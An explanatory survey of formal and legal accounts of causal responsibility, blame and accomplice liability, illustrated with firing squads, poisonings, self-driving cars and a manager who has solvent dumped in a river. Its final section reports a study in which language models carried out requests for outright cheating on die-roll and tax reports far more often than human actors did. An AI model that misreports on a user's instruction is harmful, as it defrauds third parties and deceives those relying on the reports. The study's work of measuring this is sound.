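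A different problem arises when agents act more than once. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water and takes the first. If he had no plan to try again, his degree of responsibility is 1. If he would have used the second chance had he passed up the first, the death depends on his first action only if we also change his later one, so his degree drops to 1/2 even though he was more determined to kill. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by not counting an agent's own backup actions, which gives him degree 1 in both cases.

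They also average over all the causes in which an agent takes part, whereas Chockler and Halpern's measure uses only the one that gives the highest degree. An agent's degree of responsibility also depends on how a cause is defined. When Triantafyllou and colleagues corrected for causes they considered counterintuitive in simulations of a card game, the players' degrees of responsibility changed in total by up to 50% under one method and up to 112% under another.

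### What the agent believed

The degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known, but agents usually have to act without knowing them. Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame* is the degree of responsibility that the agent should have expected, given the probabilities it assigned to different situations before acting:

degree of blame = the sum, over all situations, of (probability × degree of responsibility in that situation)

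Suppose Suzy is about to throw a rock at a bottle and considers four situations equally likely. If the bottle is already broken, her throw will not be a cause, and her degree of responsibility is 0. If Billy's rock hits at the same instant as hers, it is 1/2. If his rock arrives later, or if he doesn't throw at all, it is 1. Her degree of blame is the average over the four situations, 5/8.

The measure distinguishes bad luck from bad conduct by basing blame on what each agent believed. In the earlier firing squad of ten, where only one rifle had live bullets, each marksman's degree of blame was 1/10. His degree of responsibility is 1 if he had the live bullets and 0 if he had blanks. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has blanks can have responsibility 1 and blame 0. These values are reversed for one who is wrongly certain that he has the live bullets.

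An agent's degree of blame depends on whose beliefs are used to calculate it. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor who gives a patient a drug, not knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. By the doctor's own beliefs, the degree of blame for the patient's death is 0. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high if it is calculated from the beliefs the doctor would then have had. It can also be calculated from beliefs formed after the event. Suppose a farmer sprays insecticide, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs the neighbour $300. Before anyone is ill, the spraying has an expected cost of $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that the spraying made the difference is 1/3. This is the farmer's degree of blame, and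 it suggests damages of $100.

### What it would have cost to act otherwise

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define *blameworthiness* without using actual causes at all. They ask how far the agent could have lowered the probability of the outcome by doing something else, and what that would have cost. For an action a and an alternative a′:

blameworthiness of a relative to a′ = δ × (N − extra cost of a′)/N

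Here δ is how much more probable the outcome was with a than with a′, or 0 if it was no more probable. The extra cost is 0 if a′ costs no more than a. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost reduces the agent's blameworthiness. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value across all alternatives a′.

If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but few people would blame Bob for doing nothing. The cost factor can reflect this, but how much it reduces blame depends on N. For example, suppose the lone rifleman's captain will shoot him if he refuses to fire. If his own death has a cost of 100 and firing has a cost of 0, the rifleman's blameworthiness for the prisoner's death is 10/110, or about 0.09, when N = 110, and 0.9 when N = 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary with the situation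 and call the choice somewhat subjective, so whoever chooses N also decides how much the threat excuses the rifleman.

Blameworthiness is measured separately for each outcome. Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing. Pulling a lever would not help five of them, but it would cut the sixth person's chance of dying from 1 to 0.2. An agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling the lever has no downside, 0.8 for the sixth.

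An agent can also be blameworthy for something it did not intend. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley to save five people, knowing that it will kill one, is fully blameworthy for that death in this sense. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, however, an agent earns no praise for a good outcome that it did not intend.

The measure fails when each agent believes the others will bring about the outcome anyway. If two riflemen fire at once, each certain that the other will hit, δ is 0 for both, so neither counts as blameworthy for the death.

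### Blame for a group

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, illustrate the same failure with 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least 10 of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each correctly believes that at least 10 others will overfish, so each overfishes too. If any one fisherman had held back, the fish would almost certainly still have died, so each has blameworthiness close to 0, although together they killed all the fish. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a degree of responsibility of 1/91, because 90 others would have to hold back before one fisherman's choice could determine whether the fish died.

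Friedenberg and Halpern first measure the blameworthiness of the group. They keep Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, but compare what the group did with what it could have brought about by coordinating. The formula's cost term now includes what coordination requires, such as lobbying for catch limits or installing sensors. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordinating may be so hard that the group has almost no blameworthiness. If they could easily have fined anyone who overfished, the group is highly blameworthy.

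They then divide the group's blameworthiness among its members by the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory. Imagine that the members join the group one at a time, and record how much each adds to its blameworthiness on joining. A member's share is the average of this amount over every possible order of joining. A theorem of H. P. Young implies that no other division satisfies three conditions:

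- **Efficiency.** The members' shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- **Symmetry.** Renaming the members makes no difference.
- **Strong monotonicity.** If a member adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, the member's share is at least as large.

If the fishermen are alike and the group's blameworthiness is 1, each gets 1/100.

A second example shows how beliefs and costs affect the shares. All seven members of a committee want a bill to pass, but members may have outside reasons to vote no if they think it will pass anyway. The bill needs four yes votes, but five members vote no and it fails. Member 1 believes that each of the other six has a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believes that any n members could use social pressure to raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points, at a cost of 100n, and that changing her own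 vote would cost her 2,000. The other rows show how the results change for members who differ from her in one belief, one cost or their vote.

| Member | Group's blameworthiness | Member's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1: as described | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2: could change her vote for 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3: thinks pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4: thinks pressure costs 150n | 0.361 | 0.068 |
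| 5: thinks the others had a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6: voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The total is smaller, but member 3's share of it is larger than member 1's. If the group can do little by applying pressure, it matters more that member 3 did not change her own vote.

Not everyone accepts that a group's blame can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compares collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the way the ingredients combine, with no ingredient supplying a definite part. Cooper would presumably reject the efficiency condition. The law does not always divide liability either. Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can recover all the damages from any one of the wrongdoers. The one who pays can then try to recover part of the money from the others, and a method of division would be useful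 there. Friedenberg and Halpern mention that Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to cases in which several people add to a harm one after another, and found that it seemed to agree well with some earlier court decisions.

### Moves made at the same time

Blameworthiness depends on what agents could have changed, not on the actions that led to the outcome. The logic of action histories traces how outcomes come about, but the versions described so far allow only one action at a time, so they cannot represent two riflemen who fire together. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026) remove this restriction in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*. At each step in their model, every agent makes one move without knowing what the others are choosing, and the combination of moves determines what happens next. This combination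 is treated as a single action, called a *tick*.

The search for causes has two stages. The first applies the definition of primary and indirect causes to whole ticks. The second identifies which moves within each tick contributed to the effect. It replaces some of the moves with "wait", which does nothing, and checks whether the remaining moves would still have brought about the effect and kept it in place until the end of the scenario. A set of moves that passes this test is *minimal* if no smaller part of it would also pass. For an earlier tick, the remaining moves must instead keep the later moves possible and effective. A *causal chain* links these minimal sets from one tick to the next.

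In one version of the bottle example, Billy's stone is large enough to break the bottle in one throw, but Suzy's stones are smaller, so she needs two.

| Time | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | picks up her stones | does something else |
| 1 | throws | picks up his stone |
| 2 | does something else | does something else |
| 3 | throws again, and the bottle breaks | throws, and the bottle breaks |

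The two complete causal chains are Suzy picking up her stones and throwing twice, and Billy picking up his stone and throwing it. Either chain would have been enough to break the bottle without the other. No chain contains both final throws, because a set with both would not be minimal. If Suzy breaks the bottle with her second throw and Billy throws one step later, his throw is not in any chain.

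The chains therefore show which moves worked together. Under Halpern's modified definition, the two final throws jointly cause the breakage, and each is part of that cause. The two separate chains also show that either child could have broken the bottle alone. If the bottle had needed both final throws to break, one chain would have contained both.

### Causal, strategic and combined responsibility

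In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution*, Karimian and colleagues (2025) define one type of responsibility for something a person did and another for failing to act in a certain way. Both definitions apply to groups, including groups of one. The second definition uses *strategies*, which specify what an agent would do in every situation, including those that never arise.

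- **Causal responsibility.** Every member of the group contributed a move to the same complete causal chain. Waiting does not count.
- **Passive strategic responsibility.** The outcome happened, and at some earlier point the group had another strategy that would have prevented it, given the strategies that everyone else was following.
- **Combined responsibility.** The group has both of the above.

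They also define *active* strategic responsibility, which a group bears if its strategy guarantees the outcome whatever the others do, and if another strategy available to the group might have avoided that outcome.

The main example is an attempted murder. Two killers can each put half a lethal dose of poison in a drink. Either killer or a waiter can serve it, and a guard can step in before or while someone serves it. A murder attempt takes place if somebody serves the fully poisoned drink and the guard does not intervene. In the actual sequence of events, both killers add their poison in the first step, the waiter serves the drink in the second, and the guard does nothing. The second killer had planned to serve the drink in the third step if nobody else had done so.

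| Group | Causal | Passive strategic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| The waiter | yes | no | no |
| The guard | no | yes | no |

The causal chain consists of the two poisonings and the serving. The killers could have prevented the attempt by not poisoning the drink. The waiter could not have prevented it, because the second killer would have served the drink if she had not. The guard could have prevented it but contributed no move to the chain. A structural causal model would not separate these roles so clearly. If it includes a variable for whether the guard intervenes, his failure to intervene passes the but-for test. The waiter's serving is also a cause if we hold fixed that the second killer did not serve. All four agents would have a degree of responsibility of 1.

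The two types of responsibility are useful for different purposes. An investigator reconstructing the crime needs the causal chain, which leaves out the guard. Someone trying to prevent the next attempt should start with the agents who could have stopped this one, including the guard but not the waiter.

Karimian and colleagues say that the waiter's result fits her role as an innocent bystander. But their framework has no variable for what she knew or intended, so nothing in it makes her innocent. Her causal responsibility would be the same if she had seen the poison and wanted the victim dead. The framework assumes that every agent can see the current state and all past moves. Taken literally, this means she could have seen both killers poison the drink. Her result would also be the same if a killer had asked her to serve it. The request would not be part of the chain, because she could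 have served the drink without being asked and it would have been just as deadly.

The waiter is not strategically responsible because the second killer has a backup plan. Without that plan, the waiter could have prevented the attempt by not serving, and she would have combined responsibility like the killers, no matter how little she knew. Passive strategic responsibility is a but-for test applied to strategies, and it fails in the same cases. For example, when Suzy breaks the bottle just before Billy would have, she is causally but not strategically responsible, so she does not have combined responsibility.

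If both children throw at once, and each would have thrown whatever the other did, neither could have saved the bottle alone, so neither has strategic responsibility. Together they could have saved it, but they are not causally responsible as a group because no single chain contains moves by both. So nobody has combined responsibility for the bottle. The same reasoning would clear two riflemen who fire at once, which means the combined notion is too strict for cases of over-determination.

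It can also include too many agents in a group. Karimian and colleagues point out that if a group has passive strategic responsibility, so does any larger group that contains it. The two killers and the waiter therefore have passive strategic responsibility as a trio. The trio also has combined responsibility because all three contributed to the same chain, although the waiter alone does not have it. One should therefore look at the smallest groups that qualify. Here each killer qualifies alone, since either could have prevented the attempt by withholding half of the dose. Karimian and colleagues do not say how to divide responsibility within a group, and they leave knowledge, goals and intentions to future work.

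### Dividing responsibility when outcomes are uncertain

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility among agents. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. They crash if neither brakes, or if both brake but both fail to stop. The first car has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second has a 0.6 chance.

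Suppose neither of two cars brakes. To work out what each contributed, Mu and Najib calculate the probability of a crash if some of the cars do what they actually did and the rest do whatever makes a crash least likely.

| Cars that do not brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| the second only | 0.2 |
| the first only | 0.6 |
| both | 1 |

Adding the first car's failure to brake before the second's raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6, an increase of 0.48. Adding it afterwards raises the probability from 0.2 to 1, an increase of 0.8. The first car's share is the average of these increases, 0.64. For the second car, the increases are 0.08 and 0.4, so its share is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. The first car has the larger share because it was better able to stop. If both cars had braked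 and crashed anyway, each would have a share of 0.

This method does not excuse agents who can point to each other. When two riflemen fire at once, the shot that we add first raises the probability of death from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each rifleman's share is 1/2. But each share would also be 1/2 if it had taken both shots to kill the prisoner, whereas the degree of responsibility is 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Applying Mu and Najib's method to elections gives a similar contrast:

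| Result | Degree of responsibility of each voter for the winner | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 100–99 | 1 | 1/100 |
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |

The degree of responsibility measures how close a person's vote came to deciding the election. The Shapley share is better for dividing a fixed sum, such as a bill for damages. It also distinguishes a lone voter from one of a hundred, which Chockler and Halpern admit the degree of responsibility cannot do.

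Mu and Najib's shares depend on the agents' strategies and the true probabilities. They do not depend on what an agent believed, so a car whose software had good reason to think the road was dry would get the same share as one that detected the ice. They also do not depend on which events actually occurred, so they cannot replace a causal chain in explaining how a particular crash happened. They can, however, guide decisions in advance. Mu and Najib let each agent subtract from its expected reward a penalty proportional to its share, and show how to compute strategies where no agent would gain by changing only its own. A designer could use this to check whether cars penalized for responsibility would brake more often.

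## Responsibility for what another agent does at one's request

The measures of responsibility described so far mostly compare agents who act side by side, such as two riflemen or two drivers. When one agent acts because another asked, one first has to settle whether the requester is responsible for the result at all. A simple argument that it is runs as follows:

1. The request caused the actor's intention.
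2. The intention caused the action, and the action caused the outcome.
3. If one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third.
4. Whoever causes an outcome is responsible for it.
5. Therefore, the requester is responsible for the outcome.

Four versions of one case help to test this. A manager wants a tank of waste solvent emptied. A worker empties it into a river, and the fish die.

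- **Informed actor.** The manager asks the worker to use the river. The worker knows what is in the tank and agrees.
- **Deceived actor.** The manager tells the worker that the tank holds rainwater.
- **Threatened actor.** The worker knows what is in the tank, but the manager threatens to have him beaten if he refuses.
- **Goal only.** The manager says just that the tank must be empty by morning. The worker could call a licensed disposal firm, but he uses the river.

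Premises 2 and 3 are not always true. The worker might slip and knock the valve open before he has decided anything, and causation is not transitive, as we saw with the request that changed only the drone's route. But one can avoid both problems by asking directly whether the outcome depended on the request. If the tank would have stayed full in every version had the manager kept quiet, his request is a but-for cause of the fish dying. The remaining questions are whether anyone can cause another person's free decision (premise 1) and whether causing an outcome is enough to be responsible for it (premise 4).

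### When a free act breaks the chain

Lawyers call the main objection *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act. In the classic version, from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, a person is normally not responsible for a harm if someone else's "free, deliberate, and informed" act came in between and the two were not acting together. As an exception, Hart and Honoré accept that people who use threats, lies or authority to get others to act cause what the others do.

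The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on this principle in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where a man had supplied heroin that the victim injected himself. The court held that the supplier had not caused the death because the victim chose to inject the drug. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) points out that an addict craving his next dose is a strange choice for a clear example of free choice.

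The objection can be to premise 1 or to premise 4. *Reckless Complicity* (Kadish, 1997) describes a deep-rooted view that human actions cause things but nothing causes them. That would make premise 1 false for every free action, and would make it hard to understand why people ask each other for things. The lawyer Glanville Williams, who defended Hart and Honoré's principle in 1989, accepted that human behaviour has causes that one can study. He held only that a free and informed act breaks the *moral* connection between an earlier act and the harm. On this reading, the request did cause the worker's intention, and the objection is to premise 4.

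The principle rests on the idea that an action belongs either to the person who performs it or to the person who got them to perform it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected this. He argued that people prompt each other's voluntary actions all the time, and that what matters is how much prompting it took. If a casual remark is enough to make the worker pollute a river, the worker's character explains most of the act, but if it takes a bribe that almost nobody would refuse, the act belongs to the manager as well. Feinberg also proposed that the more a reaction is to be expected, the less likely it is to break the causal connection.

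These two ideas can conflict. A worker who does whatever he is told needs little prompting, which suggests that the act is his own, but his obedience is also entirely predictable, which keeps the manager connected to the act. *Novus Actus and Beyond* resolves the conflict by considering what the person making the request knew. Someone who consciously exploits another's weakness can't escape responsibility by pointing out how easy it was.

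In *Field*, a man who stood to inherit from his victim secretly drugged him for months to make him believe he was losing his mind, then encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky. The drink, together with a sedative, killed him. The Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction on the grounds that the victim's decision to drink was not informed, because he did not know that his companion wanted him dead. The victim did know, however, that he was drinking whisky and how strong it was. *Novus Actus and Beyond* better justifies the verdict on the grounds that the defendant had spent months giving the victim reasons to drink, and did so in order to kill him.

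An intention to cause the harm also matters when the harm comes about in an unexpected way. Courts usually excuse people from consequences they could not foresee, because an unforeseeable consequence gives nobody a reason to act differently. Someone trying to cause a death already has that reason, however the death comes about. But intention is not always enough. If a nephew suggests a cruise to his rich uncle in the hope that the ship will sink, and the uncle dies when it does, the nephew probably has not killed him.

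Hart and Honoré's principle also has trouble with cases where both people are clearly responsible. If a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer negligently shoots the hostage, a court can hold both the officer and the gunman liable. The officer acted freely enough to be answerable, but his act did not break the causal chain. So another person's free intervening act is a reason to look more closely at what the first person did, but it does not by itself cancel the first person's responsibility.

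### Accomplices and innocent agents

Criminal law holds people responsible for offences they get others to commit. Under the American federal statute reproduced in *Group Criminality*, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" an offence is punishable as a principal, meaning as if they had committed it themselves. The same applies to anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be an offence if they performed it directly.

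*Accomplice Liability* (Capps, 2020) sets out the explanation Kadish gave, in an influential 1985 article, of why the law needs a separate rule for accomplices. Suppose Alice pays Peter to take Violet's wallet while Alice distracts her. Peter's voluntary act comes between Alice's payment and the loss of the wallet, so under the doctrine of intervening causes Alice has not committed theft. The rule of complicity makes her guilty of Peter's theft. If Peter had instead programmed a drone to take the wallet, he would be the thief, because a drone does not act voluntarily, and no separate rule would be needed.

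Capps doubts that the difference between Peter and the drone matters so much. When Elizabeth Anscombe accused President Truman of committing massacres by ordering the atomic bombings of Japan, many people disputed that the bombings were massacres, but Capps knows of nobody who seriously replied that, if they were, only the pilots had committed them. He thinks the only way to be guilty of a crime is to commit it, and that both Alice and Peter committed theft.

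If the actor is not responsible, the law already takes something like this view. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Innocent agency* describes a case in which a mother who wanted her baby dead asked a nurse to give it poison. The nurse did not, but the nurse's five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The law treats the child's act as the mother's own and convicts her of murder. According to a textbook chapter, also called *Accomplice Liability*, the same holds if the actor is insane or has been coerced. This would cover the deceived worker, and also the threatened one if the threat was serious enough.

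But the law cannot always treat one person's act as another's. The textbook notes that only a witness under oath can commit perjury. Someone who tricks a witness into giving false evidence causes the false testimony but has not taken the oath. Convicting that person requires a rule about causing or encouraging what others do, rather than a pretense that the trickster testified.

### What the requester has to have had in mind

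The choice between these theories affects what a requester must have intended. A person who recklessly causes a death can be guilty of manslaughter. If getting someone to act were just another way of causing harm, recklessness should be enough to convict a requester too. But American and English law generally require an accomplice to intend to help or encourage the crime, or at least to know of it.

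Kadish gives the example of a sick employee who sends a known burglar to fetch some papers from his employer's safe and tells him the combination. The employee realizes that the burglar may come back to rob the safe, and the burglar later does. Since the employee did not intend to help with a burglary, he isn't guilty of it.

Kadish considers three reasons for this rule. The first is that an accomplice should be as culpable as the crime requires, but this doesn't rule out punishing reckless help with a crime that requires only recklessness. The second is that people could not go about their lives if they had to worry about what others might do. Kadish replies that the law already requires people to avoid gross and unjustifiable risks of causing harm, and that other people "aren't all that unpredictable". That leaves an ethic of individualism, according to which what others do is their own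 business unless one chooses to take part.

Kadish finds that ethic powerful but hard to defend. If a man drives over a mountain in winter on bald tyres and kills a hitchhiker, nobody thinks him less culpable because the accident also required rain and a sudden frost. But if a father lends his car to a daredevil son who has not learned to drive, and the son kills someone, most people think the father deserves less punishment than the son. Kadish suspects this difference in judgment reflects a deep instinct about human action more than any difference in probability. He does not recommend a new crime of reckless complicity, because he thinks the United States already overuses criminal law.

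Premise 4 is therefore false as stated. A manager who asked for the tank to be moved, with no reason to suspect that the worker would dump its contents, might be a but-for cause of the pollution without being responsible for it. A better premise is that someone who causes an outcome is responsible for it if they intended it or knowingly took an unjustifiable risk of it. The risk condition goes further than criminal law usually does, but Kadish's arguments give reason to doubt that moral responsibility requires intention.

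### Influence and control

Lorini and Sartor have tried to express secondary responsibility in logic. Using their definition of influence through a rational choice, they define *influence-based responsibility* as responsibility that depends on having caused another agent to violate a norm. If a manager influences a worker to pollute a river, the worker commits the primary violation, and the manager is responsible for having influenced him.

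When the worker is informed, this matches the law of complicity, provided that the request, or the pay that goes with it, made using the river the worker's only rational choice. The result is less clear when the manager has deceived the worker. If the norm prohibits polluting the river regardless of what the polluter knows, the deceived worker has violated it and the manager is responsible in the same way. If it prohibits only knowing pollution, the worker has not violated it, so there is no primary violation for the manager to have caused. Without something like the doctrine of innocent agency, a manager could then escape responsibility by lying to the worker.

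Online platforms can influence people's actions without a request. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) mentions ride-hailing algorithms that prompted drivers to relocate in order to create an artificial shortage and raise fares. If relocating for this purpose breaks a rule, and the platform's prices make it the drivers' best option, the platform has influenced them to break the rule. Suppose instead that the drivers think of the scheme themselves, and the platform notices but leaves its prices unchanged. That choice also guarantees that drivers who choose rationally will keep breaking the rule. The platform is responsible because it had *control* over what made the scheme profitable.

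Responsibility for control can easily apply too broadly. Once the platform has fixed its prices, a rich passenger who could have paid the drivers to stop is in the same formal position as the platform, since doing nothing guarantees that the scheme continues. A *normative* version would therefore also require that the controlling agent had a duty to prevent the violation. The platform plausibly has one, because it runs the market and profits from it, and the passenger does not. The same difficulty arises in law with omissions in general. Kadish cites Lord Macaulay, who thought that a rich man who lets a beggar starve is a bad man, but could see no clear line between him and a poor man who fails to share his rice.

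### Does being asked excuse the actor?

One might think that the worker is less responsible for acting on an intention if the manager caused it. The *four-case argument* from the free will debate, which Pereboom defends in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, seems to support this. In the argument, a Professor Plum kills a man named White.

1. Neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain directly, so that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill White.
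2. They programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason in a way that leads to the same decision.
3. His community trained him as a child to reason that way.
4. Nobody interfered, but the laws of nature and the past determined everything he does.

In all four cases Plum acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons. *Compatibilists*, who think people can be responsible even if everything they do is determined, usually require no more than that. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him responsible, so he isn't responsible in the fourth case either. Pereboom is concerned with responsibility in the sense he calls *basic desert*, which means deserving blame just for having knowingly done wrong, not because blaming would do some good.

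Even if the argument succeeds, it does not shift responsibility from the worker to the manager. The manager's intention also has causes, so if determined decisions deserve no blame, neither he nor the worker is to blame. The argument also has no special bearing on requests, because an ordinary request doesn't determine what the actor will decide.

Compatibilists have answered the manipulation argument in two ways. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, takes the *hard line* and resists the judgement that the manipulated Plum is not responsible. He argues that if it is unclear whether an ordinary person whose actions are determined is responsible, and the cases are alike, then it should also be unclear whether the manipulated Plum is. This position is consistent, but it means accepting that someone can be to blame for a decision that scientists produced in his brain.

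The *soft line* is to find a relevant difference between the cases. John Martin Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible in the second case, because being designed by someone from the start is compatible with responsibility. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that direct manipulation in the first case leaves Plum with no intentional agency, which is more basic than freedom.

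Others think the manipulator makes the difference. De Marco and Cyr, in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, compare such views with their main rival, which holds that the difference is whether the influence *bypassed* the person's own capacities for forming values and making decisions. The usual difficulty for manipulator-focused views is that a natural force could do the same thing. If a kind woman is not responsible because scientists gave her a murderer's values overnight, it seems odd to hold her responsible if a freak magnetic field did it. This counts in favour of the bypassing view, even though the experiments on manipulated actors found that people excuse an actor somewhat more when somebody planned the action.

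The same test works for the tank. The deceived worker has an excuse because he did not know what he was pouring into the river, and he would have had the same excuse if the tank had been mislabelled by accident. The threatened worker has an excuse because the consequences of refusing would have been so bad for him. He would have had a similar excuse if no manager had been involved but the tank had been about to explode and only the river was close enough. The informed worker has neither excuse, since he knew what he was pouring and was not under pressure. The request did not bypass his judgment, because he could have weighed it and refused. An actor's excuse therefore depends on the actor's own knowledge and options. It is no stronger because somebody else caused the intention, though that matters a great deal for judging the person who caused it.

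An actor that automatically adopts every requested goal, like the one in Rostamigiv and Khan's logic, is in a situation closer to Plum's first case than to an ordinary conversation. A bypassing theorist therefore has good grounds for excusing it.

### Divided or full

The tank example suggests that the manager and the worker can both be responsible without either reducing the other's responsibility. In the informed version, the worker knowingly poisoned a river when he could have refused, and the facts that make him responsible would be the same if the idea had been his own. The manager intended the same result and brought it about. If responsibility were a fixed quantity shared out among the people involved, a manager could halve his own by having a deputy pass on the order, and a worker could reduce his by having a colleague help with the valve.

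For the same reason, deceiving the worker does not move the worker's responsibility to the manager. The manager was already fully responsible when the worker was informed, and the lie is an additional wrong. Textbooks that describe accountability as shifting from the actor to the instigator are right about whom the court convicts, but the actor is one of two responsible people and has an excuse. Mao and Gratch's program contains a more serious version of this mistake, because it can take primary responsibility away from an actor whose only "coercion" was an order.

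Both agents can be fully responsible without being equally to blame. Someone who devised the plan may deserve a harsher sentence than someone who went along with it, and judges can take account of such differences. A court can also divide the cost of cleaning the river between the two, so holding both fully responsible does not require paying the victims twice.

The table shows how the main accounts apply to the four versions, assuming that the manager wanted the solvent in the river in the first three and that each worker chose rationally.

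| Version | Is the request an actual cause of the pollution? | Did the manager cause it, by Hart and Honoré's principle? | Manager's position in criminal law | Influence-based responsibility of the manager | Worker's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed actor | yes | no, unless he used his authority | accomplice | yes | full |
| Deceived actor | yes | yes | principal, through an innocent agent | yes, if an innocent act can violate the norm | none, if he had no reason to doubt the lie |
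| Threatened actor | yes | yes | principal, if the threat amounts to duress | yes, if an excused act can violate the norm | reduced or none, depending on the threat |
| Goal only | yes | no | usually none, unless he intended the river | only if using the river was the worker's one rational choice | full |

The accounts differ most over the last version. The but-for test links the manager to the pollution as strongly as before, while Hart and Honoré's principle and the law's requirement of intention tend to relieve him of responsibility. Under the improved version of premise 4, his responsibility depends on what he knew. If the disposal firm could never have come before morning, or if workers had used the river every time he gave this instruction, he knowingly took the risk.

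### Instructions that name only the goal

In the Californian case of *Luparello*, the defendant gave his men a vague instruction to get information from someone "at any cost". They failed to get it, and one of them waited outside the man's house and shot him dead. The court upheld the defendant's conviction for first-degree murder, although he had not planned the killing, because it was a natural and foreseeable result of the assault he had encouraged. Kadish objects that this convicts a man of premeditated murder for what may have been mere negligence. The rule would not cover the manager with the tank in any case, because it applies only to people who have already encouraged some other crime, and wanting an empty tank is not a crime.

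Vague instructions matter more when the actor is a machine that can work out the means by itself. Köbis and colleagues tested whether people ask for more dishonesty when they don't have to spell it out. Their 13 experiments mostly used a task in which a participant sees ten private die rolls and reports each one, earning as many cents as the number reported. Nobody can check the reports, so anyone can earn more by lying.

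In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each possible roll, choose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, or set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did so, whichever method they were offered, and the results for those who delegated were very similar to the first study's.

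| How the reports came about | What the participant had to specify | Approximate share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Participant reported | each report | 95% |
| Rules for the machine | what to report for each roll | 75% |
| Example data | which examples to copy | 50% |
| Dial | how much weight to give to profit | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by *moral cost*. Most people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and a dial lets them profit from cheating without telling the machine to lie. The fall from 95% to 75% surprised them, because someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to be as explicit as someone who lies in person.

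Vagueness alone may not explain the results, however. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, which can be as vague as the writer likes. By their own classification, only about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules and far less than with the dial. Independent human raters put the figure at 40%, so some writers may have judged their own instructions too leniently. Even so, the dial seems to do more than leave the method unspecified, since it also offers "maximize profit" as a ready-made and apparently legitimate choice.

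Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intention, delegating a lie can make it unintended. A person who reports a 6 after rolling a 2 chooses to make a false report, and so intends the lie. A person who turns the dial to "maximize profit" only turns a dial, and the false reports are outcomes of that action. The person values the reports for being high, not for being false, and would have been just as happy with ten real sixes, so the test counts the falsehood as an unintended side effect. It does so even though the machine could raise the profit in this task only by lying. If requesters were responsible only for what they intended, they could reliably avoid responsibility by using the dial. Knowing what the machine will do therefore has to be enough to make the requester responsible, at least when there is only one way to achieve the goal.

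How the actor responds to the request also matters. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to 975 other people, who earned more if they complied, and to four language models from 2023 and 2024. Nearly everyone obeyed requests for honesty. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time, while many of the people refused and reported honestly. The difference remained when each kind of actor received instructions written for the other.

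A further study used a tax-reporting task instead of dice rolls. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their income, 35% of which would go to the Red Cross. People who instructed machines intended them to declare 82.9% of the income, slightly less than the 85.0% intended by people who instructed humans. The models complied with about 60% of the requests for full cheating in this task, while human actors complied with only about 25% to 40% across the two tasks.

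Warning the model against dishonesty reduced misreporting, but general warnings were less effective than specific ones. Köbis and colleagues tested three warnings: a reminder that dishonesty is unfair, a reminder that misreporting the roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They placed each either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The ban at the end of the request worked best, but someone would have to write a new one for every task.

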